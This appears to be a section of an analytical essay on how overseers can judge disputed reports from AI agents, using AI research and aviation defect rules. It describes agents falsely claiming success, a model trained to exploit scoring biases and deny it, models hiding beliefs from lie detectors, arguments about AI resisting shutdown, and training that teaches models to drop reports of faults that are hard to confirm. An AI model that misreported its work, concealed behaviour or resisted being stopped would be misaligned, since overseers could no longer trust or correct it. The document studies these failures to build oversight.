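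Gorbett and colleagues calculated how often a claim was false when two models both accepted it in their ordinary answers. The typical figure ranged from 8 to 37 per cent across three datasets and was below 3 per cent on a fourth, made up of simple factual statements.

An overseer can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answer by asking each model, separately, about two contradictory claims, for example whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether 61 is smaller than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and if two models do this, they share an error. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

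Disagreement between models is still useful. In the tests with classifiers, it exposed about 40 per cent of the better model's errors. But those tests probably overstate the value of a second opinion, because both models judged fixed claims, whereas in a real dispute the second model often reads what the first one wrote.

### Judges that read the agent's own account

An agent's account of its work can mislead a second model even if the two have different weaknesses. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied false success, where an agent reports that a task is complete but the state of the system shows it is not. For example, an airline's agent tells a customer it has refunded $686 to their card, but the database contains no refund.

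In AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps for email, payments and shopping, false successes made up 75.8 per cent of failures (1,425 of 1,879). Advani included only agent designs that sometimes reported failure, and left out runs that ended without a report. The models were also fairly old, such as GPT-4o. In the other benchmark, tau2-bench, newer models acted as customer-service agents, and false successes ranged from 13 per cent of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

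Advani then asked five language models to read tau2-bench transcripts and judge whether the agent had completed its task. Each judge's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false success as more doubtful than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt. Advani also compared how three of the judges rated different kinds of failed runs. They rated runs that ended in a confident claim as more complete than runs that ended in an admission, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

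Confident language was only part of the problem. Hiding the agent's closing message raised the best score only from 0.58 to 0.64, and hiding everything the agent had written gave 0.61. The judges could still see the users' requests and what the agent's tools had returned, but they made poor use of this information. Telling them exactly what the task required did not help.

The best score on AppWorld, 0.54, is weak evidence against the judges because even a perfect judge would have scored about 0.5. The test compared false successes with admitted failures, and the agent had not completed the task in either group, so a perfect judge would have called every run incomplete. Scores well below 0.5 are stronger evidence against the judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 0.27 and 0.37, depending on the prompt, so it usually rated the false successes as more likely to be complete than the admitted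 failures.

On tau2-bench, a simple statistical detector trained on the wording of earlier runs caught 72 per cent of the false successes when it flagged the most suspicious 10 per cent of runs. The best AI judge caught 13 per cent when it flagged the same share. Half of the detector's flags were false alarms. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed about 20 to 25 per cent of the verdicts of both the detector and the judges.

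None of the judges saw the final state of the database. If they had, they could have checked whether this booking has a refund of $686 instead of deciding whether a conversation sounds finished. A program can make that check, and the agent's tone does not affect the result. Both benchmarks marked the agents' work with programs of this kind. A language model could make the check too, but it would have to read the record correctly, and Advani did not test how well models do that.

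Limited evidence suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can see the state. In tau2-bench's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently, false successes made up 3 per cent of failures, against 45 per cent in the airline tasks and 47 per cent in retail. But the telecom tasks also differed in other ways, and they produced only 15 false successes.

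Even a perfect check of the state covers only what somebody thought to look for. It could confirm the refund and miss that the agent had also cancelled the customer's return flight.

### Which second source is most independent

The table ranks five possible second sources by how few of the first report's errors they are likely to share.

| Second source, most independent first | What it may share with the disputed report | What it is good for |
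|---|---|---|
| A fixed program that checks the end state | A misreading of the task, if the agent wrote the program | Finding out whether the result exists |
| A replay from a saved state | Gaps in the record of what the agent did | Finding out when and how the failure happens |
| Another model | Common misconceptions, and often the agent's own account | Finding mistakes in reasoning |
| A tool that reads the model's internal activity | Anything the model itself has got wrong | Finding out whether the model is hiding something |
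| The same model asked again | Nearly everything except chance | Catching a random slip |

Checking the end state comes first because it doesn't depend on what the agent wrote or how it reasoned. A replay like those of Luo and colleagues comes close because it repeats the recorded commands without relying on the agent's opinion, but somebody still has to check the result.

A second model is more useful for settling these disputes than a tool that reads the agent's internal activations, because most mistakes are probably sincere. If an agent has misread its instructions, its activations will contain the same misreading, so an accurate reading of them will match the agent's report. Such a tool is more useful when the agent's report differs from what its activations contain.

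Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) tested that situation in *Split Personality Training*. They used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the scoring of its answers and to deny doing so. They added a reviewer to the model, a small set of extra weights that they switched on only after the model had answered. The reviewer could draw on the model's activations. They compared the reviewer with the altered model and with the original Llama, which had no hidden training.

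| Reviewer | Bad answers flagged | Clean answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, asked again | 0% | 0% |
| The original Llama | 46.1% | 1.7% |
| The added reviewer | 96.6% | 4.7% |

Asking the model again was useless, as its training was designed to ensure. Flags from the original Llama and the added reviewer were about equally informative, multiplying the odds of a bad answer by 27 and 21 respectively. But a pass from the added reviewer was much more informative than one from the original Llama, cutting the odds by 96 per cent rather than 45. These are the best results from several versions of the prompt, on one model with one kind of concealed behaviour.

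Other tools have been much less reliable on models trained to lie. *Did you lie?* describes tests on 13 models trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's sex. The tests used only answers where the model's written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Tools were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. Two classifiers that read activations had typically scored 0.85 and 0.81 when a prompt told the underlying models to lie. On the models trained to lie, they scored 0.52 and 0.65. A tool that caught 65 per cent of lies and wrongly flagged 35 per cent of honest answers would multiply the odds of a lie by only 1.9.

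A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the same models, but the researchers had selected the answers in a way that favoured the language model. Written reasoning may also become less revealing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which is one reason Anthropic wants better tools for reading activations.

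One newer tool translates a model's activations into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. They found cases where the activations indicated that the model was being tested, though its output never mentioned this, and other methods supported the finding. Anthropic now bases some of its monitors on such tools, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, also describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

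In a dispute, a flag from one of these tools is a good reason to investigate further, but a pass should usually be given little weight.

### When only AI can check AI

Some work has no end state that a program can check, and there may be too much of it for people to read. An agent might report that it has reviewed 2,000 papers and found no evidence that a drug is harmful. If people cannot repeat the review, only another AI system can give a second opinion on all of it.

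Making more of the work checkable by a program can help settle the dispute. An agent can write a mathematical proof for the proof checker Coq, which will reject a faulty step however persuasive the explanation is. People then only have to confirm that the proven statement is the one they wanted. For the drug review, a program could at least check that every quotation appears in the cited paper.

Overseers need to know how often the second model catches faults that the first one missed. Suppose they plant 100 faults, and each model misses 40 when tested alone. If the misses were independent, both models would miss about 16 of the same faults. If they actually miss 30 of the same faults, the second model catches only 10 of the 40 that the first one missed. Its detection rate on those faults is 25 per cent, compared with 60 per cent overall, and the lower rate is the better guide in a dispute.

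In another approach, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than they do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people and several models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, in three turns of at most 100 words. Judges chose which statement they believed, once before reading the debate and once after.

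| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one AI arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

People's accuracy rose to 57.6 per cent, which is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. They started below 50 per cent partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a mistaken belief about the subject. Hearing from a single adviser did not help. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. In most of the other experiments with AI judges, debate produced no comparable gain, and adding more AI judges did not significantly improve their accuracy.

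Letting the judges talk to each other could also make matters worse. On panels of similar AI judges, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up more often than a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it. The reverse was true on more varied panels.

Both debaters were the same model, so neither could mention a fact the model did not know. Carro and colleagues also describe earlier research in which debate worked better when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. In a dispute about an agent's work, the log could serve as that text, and a judge could ask for the exact entry supporting each claim.

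An AI reviewer can also flag problems that don't exist. In one variant of Dietz and colleagues' method, the added reviewer again flagged 96.6 per cent of bad answers, but it also flagged 22 per cent of clean ones instead of 4.7 per cent. If 50 of every 1,000 answers are bad, both variants would correctly flag about 48. The more accurate variant would also flag about 45 clean answers and the other about 209, so false alarms would make up about half of the more accurate variant's flags and four-fifths of the other's.

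Someone has to work through those flags, as curl's security team did with the five vulnerabilities Mythos had marked as confirmed. An overseer can reduce the work by requiring the reviewer to supply something a program can test, such as an input that makes the software fail if the report concerns a software bug. If the software fails on that input, the overseer no longer has to decide which model to believe. If the reviewer can't supply one, the problem may still be real, but the report remains unconfirmed.

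## What should be done while the dispute is open, and who decides?

An overseer often has to act before anyone knows whether a disputed report is right. The system can carry on as before, carry on under restrictions or stop, and somebody needs the authority to choose. Airlines make this choice every day and have written rules for much of it. Theoretical work on AI has concentrated instead on the possibility that the system may not accept the decision.

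### When a precaution is worth its cost

Let p be the chance of a fault, C the cost of a precaution that turns out to be needless, and L the loss from ignoring a real fault. Taking the precaution wastes C only if there is no fault, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Ignoring the report has an expected cost of p × L. The precaution is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as

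p > C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose pausing an agent for a day costs $500 and ignoring a real fault would cost $50,000. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 500 ÷ 50,500, or about 1 per cent, so an overseer who is 98 per cent sure that the report is wrong should still pause the agent.

Most alarms easily pass that test. In the earlier example, the chance of a fault was still 33 per cent after an alarm and a clean inspection. With the terminal agents' average multiplier of 6.3, the chance of a fault after an alarm would be below 1 per cent only if fewer than about one job in 600 had a fault.

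The formula assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. If a pause would prevent only a fifth of it, because most of the damage has already happened, L falls to $10,000 and the threshold rises to nearly 5 per cent.

Cheaper precautions have lower thresholds. The table uses invented costs and assumes that each precaution would prevent the full $50,000 loss.

| Precaution | Cost if needless | Worth taking if the chance of a fault exceeds |
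|---|---|---|
| Hold the disputed payment for an hour | $20 | 0.04% |
| Let the agent read files but not change them for a day | $100 | 0.2% |
| Pause the agent for a day | $500 | 1% |
| Hire temporary staff to replace the agent for a month | $20,000 | 29% |

The first three precautions do little harm, largely because the overseer can reverse them. If somebody refutes the report after ten minutes, the overseer can release the payment with little loss, but a company that has hired staff for a month still has to pay them. It therefore makes sense to start with a precaution that is easy to undo and take a more expensive one only if the evidence gets stronger.

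A pause is harder to justify when the damage can be undone. If a backup would cut the loss from $50,000 to $2,000, the probability of loss needed to justify a day's pause rises from 1 to 20 per cent.

Stopping can also be dangerous. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave some records in the old system and some in the new one. Before the overseer can use the formula, someone has to work out what a pause would do at that moment.

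### Flying with a known defect

American airlines cannot ground an aircraft for every broken part, but regulations limit when they can fly with one. Under eCFR's *§ 91.213 Inoperative instruments and equipment*, with some exceptions, nobody may take off with inoperative equipment unless the aircraft has an approved minimum equipment list, which names the items that may be out of order during a flight. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains how the lists work in *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023).

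A board of specialists draws up a master list for each type of aircraft. Each airline then writes its own version, which may be stricter but never more lenient. An item that affects airworthiness and is not on the list has to work. The airline has 3, 10 or 120 calendar days to repair most listed items, depending on their category and not counting the day of discovery. Some items have their own limits. After the deadline, the aircraft may not fly until the airline has made the repair.

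An airline can extend a 3-day or 10-day limit once, by no more than the original period, and should notify the FAA within 24 hours. The FAA can withdraw this privilege from an airline that abuses it.

Many items also come with conditions. An aircraft may fly without working de-icing equipment if it stays out of icing conditions, or without a landing light if it does not fly at night. The airline has to replace vague conditions in the master list, such as "as required by" the regulations, with specific ones, such as "provided flight remains below" 24,000 feet.

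The rules also cover intermittent faults. An item counts as inoperative if it is "not consistently functioning normally" within its limits, so an airline does not have to reproduce a fault before treating the item as defective.

A company could write a similar list for an AI agent. It could base the list on the agent's tools and permissions, which it knows, since nobody can list every way a language model might go wrong. For example, it could decide in advance that an agent with a disputed payment record may still draft invoices for three days but may not send money. After three days, the restriction should stay in place until somebody settles the dispute. If the permission came back automatically, the company could wait out the restriction instead of settling the dispute.

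Several small restrictions can add up to a large risk. The FAA warns that a defect in one system can affect another, and expects supervisors to review how many repairs are outstanding on each aircraft. Similarly, an agent might be safe when it lacks either its test environment or its backups, but unsafe when it lacks both.

The FAA's rules for handling a defect change at take-off. If a crew discovers a defect while taxiing, the airline must repair it or formally defer the repair before take-off. After take-off, the equipment list no longer applies, and the crew follow the flight manual and emergency checklists. They can't stop for repairs in flight, so the airline deals with the defect before the next take-off.

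AI agents have similar points of no return, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending money abroad. An overseer should settle open disputes, or restrict the agent, before it reaches such a point. If a dispute arises afterwards, the overseer needs a plan already in place to finish or reverse the job safely.

### Who may stop the work and who may restart it

In aviation, many people can keep an aircraft on the ground, but far fewer can declare a defect safe to fly with. The airline, the pilot and, on scheduled American flights, the dispatcher are all responsible for making sure the aircraft is airworthy, so any of them who doubts this has good reason not to let it leave.

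Clearing a defect usually requires specific qualifications. UK CAA's *M.A.403 Aircraft defects* allows only authorised certifying staff to decide whether a defect seriously endangers a flight and whether its repair can wait. The main exception is the minimum equipment list, which pilots can also use because specialists have already made the judgement. For light aircraft, UK CAA's *ML.A.403 Aircraft defects* gives pilots more freedom, including to defer defects in equipment the aircraft is not required to carry.

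In the United States, a flight crew may defer some repairs without returning to the gate. The pilot reports the symptom, but unless the FAA has approved otherwise, only qualified maintenance staff may do the diagnosis needed to decide which deferral applies.

The costs in the formula explain this arrangement. A needless stop costs C and a wrong release costs L, which is usually much larger. Suppose five people can each pause an agent, and each does so needlessly on 1 per cent of days. The agent will lose about 5 per cent of its days, at $500 a time. If releasing it requires two people, each of whom would wrongly clear a faulty agent 20 per cent of the time, both will do so 4 per cent of the time. (That assumes their errors are independent, which is unlikely if they read the same summary.)

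The person who clears a defect should also have no stake in the outcome. Transport Canada's *Standard 726* recommends that the person responsible for an airline's maintenance control be on the airline's own staff, to avoid a conflict of interest, and rules out employees of a maintenance contractor. The Post Office, by contrast, relied on Fujitsu's assurances about its own system. For an AI agent, the same principle would exclude the agent itself, the company that sold it and the manager who has a deadline for the job.

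The reviewer needs technical knowledge as well as independence. Khan and colleagues cite research in which technicians trained in set procedures did as well on familiar faults as those taught how the system worked, but worse on new ones. AI agents regularly fail in ways that no procedure covers, so the reviewer should understand the agent's tools and how they connect.

### Reports that keep coming back

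Repeat-defect rules are meant to stop technicians from repeatedly clearing the same fault. Transport Canada treats a defect as recurring if the same type of failure happens three times on one aircraft within 15 flights of a repair for it. The airline must then make the defect's history visible at every base the aircraft uses, and whoever attempts the next repair must take into account the methods already tried.

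This is a crude version of the sequential test described earlier, but it works well. At the warning rates used there (30 per cent of flights for a faulty unit, 5 per cent for a sound one), the chance of at least three warnings in 15 flights is 87 per cent for the faulty unit and 4 per cent for the sound one. But the count of 15 flights starts at a repair, so it may never start if technicians close every complaint as "could not duplicate" and repair nothing.

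The industry has no single threshold for calling a unit rogue. A reliability analyst told Avionics Magazine that some companies use three removals in a year, others three in three months, and others one removal after less than 250 hours.

Carroll (2001), who managed reliability engineering at US Airways, gives a better definition in *Component No Fault Found*. A unit is rogue if it repeatedly lasts only a short time in service, it shows the same fault each time, and replacing it fixes the problem. The last condition distinguishes a rogue unit from a sound unit in a faulty aircraft. Checking it requires the aircraft's maintenance history and a record of where each numbered unit has been.

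Some airlines run this check deliberately. If a technician is unsure about a unit, the airline fits a spare and puts the original on a "hold" shelf. If the fault returns, the cause is probably elsewhere. If it doesn't, the original is more likely to be faulty, although one flight without the fault proves little if the fault is intermittent.

Once a company has identified a rogue unit, it can test the unit harder or get rid of it. Collins puts such units through thermal shock and other tests that it does not normally run. Some repair stations refuse to take back a unit that the manufacturer keeps returning as fault-free. An avionics manager at one of them said the aim was to get the bad unit "out of the marketplace" as well as out of the aircraft, because otherwise the next customer would have the same problem.

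An overseer can test an AI installation in the same way, by moving the disputed work to a fresh installation of the same model and then adding the old one's memory, tools and permissions one at a time. If the fault appears after the memory is copied, the cause is probably in the memory. Retiring the old installation without this test might solve the problem, but the fault will come back if the company copies the same memory into the replacement.

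ARINC 672, *Guidelines for the Reduction of No Fault Found (NFF)* (2008), turns these practices into a process for the whole airline industry. In its four steps, staff identify equipment whose removals nobody can explain, establish the most likely source of the problem, choose a solution, and implement it and record the result. The source may lie in design and production, flight operations, or work at the aircraft or in the shop, so staff do not begin by blaming the technician who removed the part. ARINC accepts that the industry will never eliminate these cases.

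Khan and colleagues think ARINC's definition of the problem is too narrow because it covers only equipment that somebody removed. That definition misses a fault that a pilot reports, a technician cannot find and everyone then forgets. The AI equivalent would be to review only the disputes that led to a pause, which would leave out every alarm that an overseer dismissed.

### Sending the fault data with the unit

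A repairer can consider earlier reports only if they arrive with the unit. In 2017 the US Navy's intermediate workshops still did not receive the fault codes that aircraft had recorded in flight, although the squadrons had them. *Demonstration of Sensor Data Integration Across Naval Aviation Maintenance* (Jolodosky and Zolotov, 2018) describes a trial in which one workshop received these codes.

The workshop normally diagnosed radar parts on a test bench, which stopped at the first failure it detected, even if that failure was only a symptom. Staff replaced a component, reran the test and often found another problem. In the trial, squadrons sent a printout of the built-in test's codes with each part, and a spreadsheet suggested which components were most likely faulty. Workshop staff did not have to follow the suggestions. They acted directly on codes they knew well, had less familiar ones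 checked on the aircraft, and ignored others.

| Average per repair | Before the trial (213 repairs) | Notes showed fault data available (39 repairs) | All repairs tagged for the trial (70 repairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days in the workshop | 18.4 | 10.2 | 12.5 |
| Parts ordered | 5.39 | 3.05 | 4.29 |
| Hours of active work | 21.9 | 17.8 | 23.9 |

The 70 tagged repairs are a fairer test than the 39 that Jolodosky and Zolotov emphasise, where the time fell by 45 per cent. They picked out the 39 afterwards from technicians' notes, and a technician may be more likely to mention the data when it helped. The 70 tagged repairs took 32 per cent fewer days than before, even though the hours of active work rose by 9 per cent, so much of the saving probably came from less time waiting for parts.

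Even the 32 per cent is uncertain. The workshop did not assign repairs to the two methods at random, and a long repair that began late in the trial might not have finished in time to be counted. Jolodosky and Zolotov calculated a 4 per cent chance of getting by luck an average as low as 10.2 days from the earlier repairs, but this does not allow for how they selected the 39.

In some of the excluded repairs, the codes pointed to the radar's transmitter but the squadron had sent in its receiver. Jolodosky and Zolotov assume that the squadron had attached the wrong codes. But the codes may have been right and the squadron may have removed the wrong part. In that case, the workshop should have asked about the mismatch before repairing anything.

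Sending the original report along with the logs takes an AI agent almost no effort. The trial suggests that the report would help an investigator who treats it as a lead and checks it when its meaning is unclear.

### A rule written before the alarm

A prepared rule is most valuable when nobody has time to investigate. On 20 July 1969, as Apollo 11's lunar module descended to the Moon, its guidance computer raised a 1202 alarm. The astronauts did not know what it meant and asked Houston. Don Eyles, who wrote part of the landing software, describes this in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (2004).

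Shortly before the flight, a similar alarm in a simulation had led the guidance officer, Steve Bales, to call off the landing, but the instructors decided afterwards that it could have continued. The flight director, Gene Kranz, then told the team to work out a response to every such alarm, and an engineer, Jack Garman, wrote them down. After a 1202 alarm, the landing could continue as long as the alarm did not become continuous and the computer was still guiding the spacecraft properly. When the real alarm came, Garman told Bales this, and the astronauts had permission to continue within about half a minute.

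The alarm was correct. The computer had more work than it could finish because signals from a radar that the landing did not need were taking up its time. It responded as its designers had intended, by restarting and dropping less important tasks. Houston did not know the cause during the descent, but the controllers could still apply the rule because it depended on how often the alarm came up and whether the guidance was still good. They could see both on their own screens.

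A rule like this is reliable only if the people who write it understand the system. Garman and the programmers knew what the software would do when overloaded, but few people understand a language model that well. Overseers of an AI agent can still rehearse disputes and write down which observations would allow the work to continue. The rehearsal may be the most useful part, since a wrong decision in a simulation led to Garman's list.

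### When the system thinks its overseers are wrong

An AI agent might object to being stopped, and theorists have asked when a system that aims to serve people would let them stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that does not know how much a person would value an action. The robot can take the action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

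Suppose the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always knows which case is true, they will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so deferring to them is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot has a reason to leave the off switch alone because the person's decision gives it information.

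This reason weakens if people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which is more than acting is worth only if e is below 40 per cent. Whenever the possible gain and loss are equal, deferring is better than acting only if the person's error rate is lower than the chance that the action is bad. A robot that is 99 per cent sure its action is good would defer only to a person who was wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

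*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that works out what they really want can serve them better than one that obeys every order. But this advantage depends on the robot having a good model of what people care about. If the model leaves out something important, the robot may confidently disobey an order that was right. The paper suggests that robots should err on the side of obedience. A robot with a sound model should mostly obey early on, before it has learned much, so the paper proposes treating frequent disobedience at that stage as a warning that something is probably wrong with the model.

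Carey (2018) makes this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, giving examples in which a mistake in the robot's beliefs or programming removes its reason to accept being switched off. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the related objection that uncertainty provides only temporary protection. Once a system has learned all it thinks it can from people, it learns nothing new from their attempt to stop it, and it will resist if its conclusions about their aims are wrong.

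These objections matter in a dispute about faults because a system that has misread its task may be very confident, and in this model confidence makes it stop deferring. HAL attributed the disagreement to human error, as a robot in the off-switch game would if it were sure enough of itself. A company should therefore be able to stop the agent through permissions and software that the agent cannot change, rather than rely on it agreeing to stop.

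Developers also try to train models to accept correction even when the models disagree. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine legitimate human oversight. Claude may argue, and may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape to get its way. If Anthropic tells it to stop, it should stop and state any disagreement. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so Claude might have mistaken beliefs or values without knowing it. Anthropic also prefers Claude to raise concerns before starting a task rather than abandon it halfway, because stopping partway can do more harm than not starting.

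OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by who gives them and tells the model not to pursue aims of its own, such as avoiding shutdown. It says the model should point out apparent mistakes but generally leave the decision to the person. The 2025 version adds that an agent working on its own should stay within an agreed scope, including a time when it must stop unless someone renews its permission.

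Both documents are clearer about orders to stop than about orders to continue. If an agent reports a serious fault and its overseer tells it to ignore the fault, Claude is more explicitly allowed to decline than OpenAI's models are. Neither document can establish whether the fault exists. Both describe how the developer wants its models to behave, and a trained model may not always behave that way.

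Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, ignore or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The article also mentions the tendency to trust automated output too much. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

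Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices. The article requires a way to stop the system but has no rule on who may restart it after a dispute.

### A protocol for an AI agent

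The table combines these rules into a protocol for a company that uses an AI agent. The last column shows which rows rest on evidence about AI systems and which rest on an analogy with aviation or on theory.

| Dispute | Interim action | Evidence to save | Time limit | Who may clear it | Escalate if | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reports a fault, but checks find nothing | Hold work that depends on the suspect part | The report, the test results and the exact versions tested | 3 days | A technical reviewer who did not do the work | The test could not have revealed the fault | Analogy with equipment lists |
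| Agent admits a harmful act that nobody can confirm | Remove the permission the act would have needed | Full context, action logs and tool settings | 1 day | Security staff with independent logs | Logs are missing or support the admission | Evidence that some models confess falsely; action by analogy |
| Agent reports success, but a person saw an error | Pause the job and stop the agent from "fixing" it | The state of the system, the inputs and the person's own words | 1 day | Someone who has checked the result directly | Another user reports the same error | Evidence on false success; action partly by analogy |
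| Agent claims a full review, but the log shows a gap | Treat the missing part as not done | The log of files and commands | Before anyone uses the review | A reviewer who confirms that the gap is filled | The gap affects safety or a large sum | Evidence on overclaiming |
| The same fault returns three times in 15 jobs | Withdraw that installation | All earlier reports and attempted fixes | 10 days | An engineer who has read the whole history | Moving the work does not reveal the cause | Analogy with repeat-defect rules |
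| Agent objects to being stopped | Stop it and record the objection | The objection and any evidence for it | 1 day to answer it | The service's owner, with a technical reviewer | The agent tries to get round the stop | Theory and developers' policies |

When a time limit runs out, the restriction stays in place and the dispute goes to someone with more authority or better tests. The limits are starting points, loosely modelled on the airlines' categories, and a company should change them once it knows how long its own investigations take.

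The evidence mostly shows that particular kinds of false report occur and that certain records can expose them. OverclaimBench, for example, supports checking an agent's claims against a log, but it did not test whether treating a mismatch as unfinished work leads to better decisions. No experiment has compared a complete protocol of this kind with leaving the decision to an overseer's judgement.

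The repeat rule should count only reports of the same fault, because unrelated false alarms could otherwise trigger it. If an agent's checks raise false alarms on 9.75 per cent of sound jobs, as the average terminal agent's do, about 17 per cent of sound installations will raise at least three in 15 jobs. Even with this restriction, a shared cause such as a bad instruction could make every installation look defective, so the engineer should check whether the others have the same problem before withdrawing one.

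### Too many alarms and too few reviewers

Suppose the company's agent does 1,000 jobs a week, gets 10 per cent of them wrong, and checks its work as accurately as the average terminal agent. It will raise about 149 alarms a week, 61 of them correct. Two reviewers who can each investigate 30 alarms a week will leave 89 uninvestigated. By the end of the month there will be more than 350 open disputes, nearly all past their time limit, and the reviewers will be under pressure to close them without investigating. People already tend to ignore alarms that are often false, and a growing queue gives them another reason to do so.

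The company could first give the easy cases to a program. If the program can settle half of the alarms by checking the result directly, about 75 remain. Grouping reports with the same cause might remove another fifth, which leaves 60, exactly what the reviewers can handle. Without spare capacity, any busy week would create a backlog that an average week could not clear, so the company should also hire another reviewer or give the agent less work. Without the program and the grouping, two reviewers could support only about 400 jobs a week.

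Reviewers should also rank alarms by how much money each hour of investigation is likely to save, rather than by order of arrival or likelihood of being right. An alarm with a 41 per cent chance of preventing a $200 loss is worth $82 on average, while one with a 5 per cent chance of preventing a $50,000 loss is worth $2,500. If both take an hour to investigate, the second should come first. For the smallest losses, the company may do better to let the work continue and pay for the occasional mistake.

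Each week, reviewers should still investigate a random few of the lowest-ranked alarms and some jobs on which the agent raised no alarm. The FAA's *Developing and Implementing an Air Carrier Continuing Analysis and Surveillance System* (2010) describes American airlines' similar duty to check that their maintenance system as a whole is working. If the sample shows that reviewers are dismissing real faults to keep up with the queue, the company should reduce the agent's workload until they can review its alarms properly.

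## How does training on the verdict change what a system reports?

Reviewers' verdicts close disputes, but they also change the model's later reports if the developer trains the model on them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends on whether overseers confirmed a report, the model's later reports will shift towards the kinds that overseers confirm. By contrast, when a technician writes "no fault found" against a warning from a built-in test, the circuit that raised it stays the same and will raise it again under the same conditions.

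The reports that overseers confirm are not always the true ones. In the off-switch game, the robot could learn what a person wanted from that person's decision, but a verdict of "unconfirmed" may depend more on the overseers' tests than on the fault.

### When reporting a fault pays

Suppose the model puts the probability that a fault is real at p. Overseers can confirm a share v of real faults, and they never confirm a fault that does not exist. A confirmed report earns r, an unconfirmed one costs c, and silence earns nothing. The chance of confirmation is pv, so the expected payoff from reporting is

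pvr − (1 − pv)c = pv(r + c) − c

Reporting pays only if this is above zero, which means

p > c ÷ (v(r + c))

Training reinforces whatever behaviour has been rewarded on average in similar situations, which pushes the model towards the same rule even if it never does this calculation.

If r = c, the threshold is 1/(2v). When v is below one half, the threshold is above 1, so the model does not report even a fault to which it assigns probability 1. In the F-16 radar data, 28 per cent of reported faults led to a repair. Using that rate as v, with r and c both set at 1, reporting such a fault has an expected value of 0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44. The reward would have to be about 2.6 times the penalty to bring the expected value up to zero.

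The table shows how sure the model has to be before a report pays.

| Share of real faults that overseers can confirm | r = c | r = 3c | r = 10c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56% | 28% | 10% |
| 60% | 83% | 42% | 15% |
| 28% | Never | 89% | 32% |

An overseer may want to hear about much less likely faults. In the earlier example, pausing an agent was worthwhile if the chance of a fault was above about 1 per cent. For the system to benefit on average from reporting a fault at that probability, with v = 0.28, the reward would have to be about 360 times the penalty.

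The rule also discourages reports of some faults more than others. Suppose r = 3c, and overseers can confirm 90 per cent of steady faults but only 20 per cent of intermittent ones. A model that reports 100 real faults of each kind gets 110 of its 200 reports confirmed, or 55 per cent. Reporting an intermittent fault lowers the model's expected reward, so training gradually removes those reports, and the confirmed share rises to 90 per cent. The model's reports would seem much more reliable to the overseers, even though it had stopped reporting half the faults it detects.

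One remedy is to penalise the model for not reporting a fault that later comes to light. Suppose 28 per cent of unreported faults come to light and the penalty for each is 3c. With r = c and v = 0.28, the model should then report any fault it thinks is more than 71 per cent likely, whereas without the penalty it should report none.

Another option is to penalise only the reports that overseers refute. If they can refute a share f of false reports, reporting is worthwhile when pvr > (1 − p)fc. A fault the model is certain of is then always worth reporting, because the model can't be penalised for it. If r = c and v and f are both 0.28, the threshold for p is 50 per cent.

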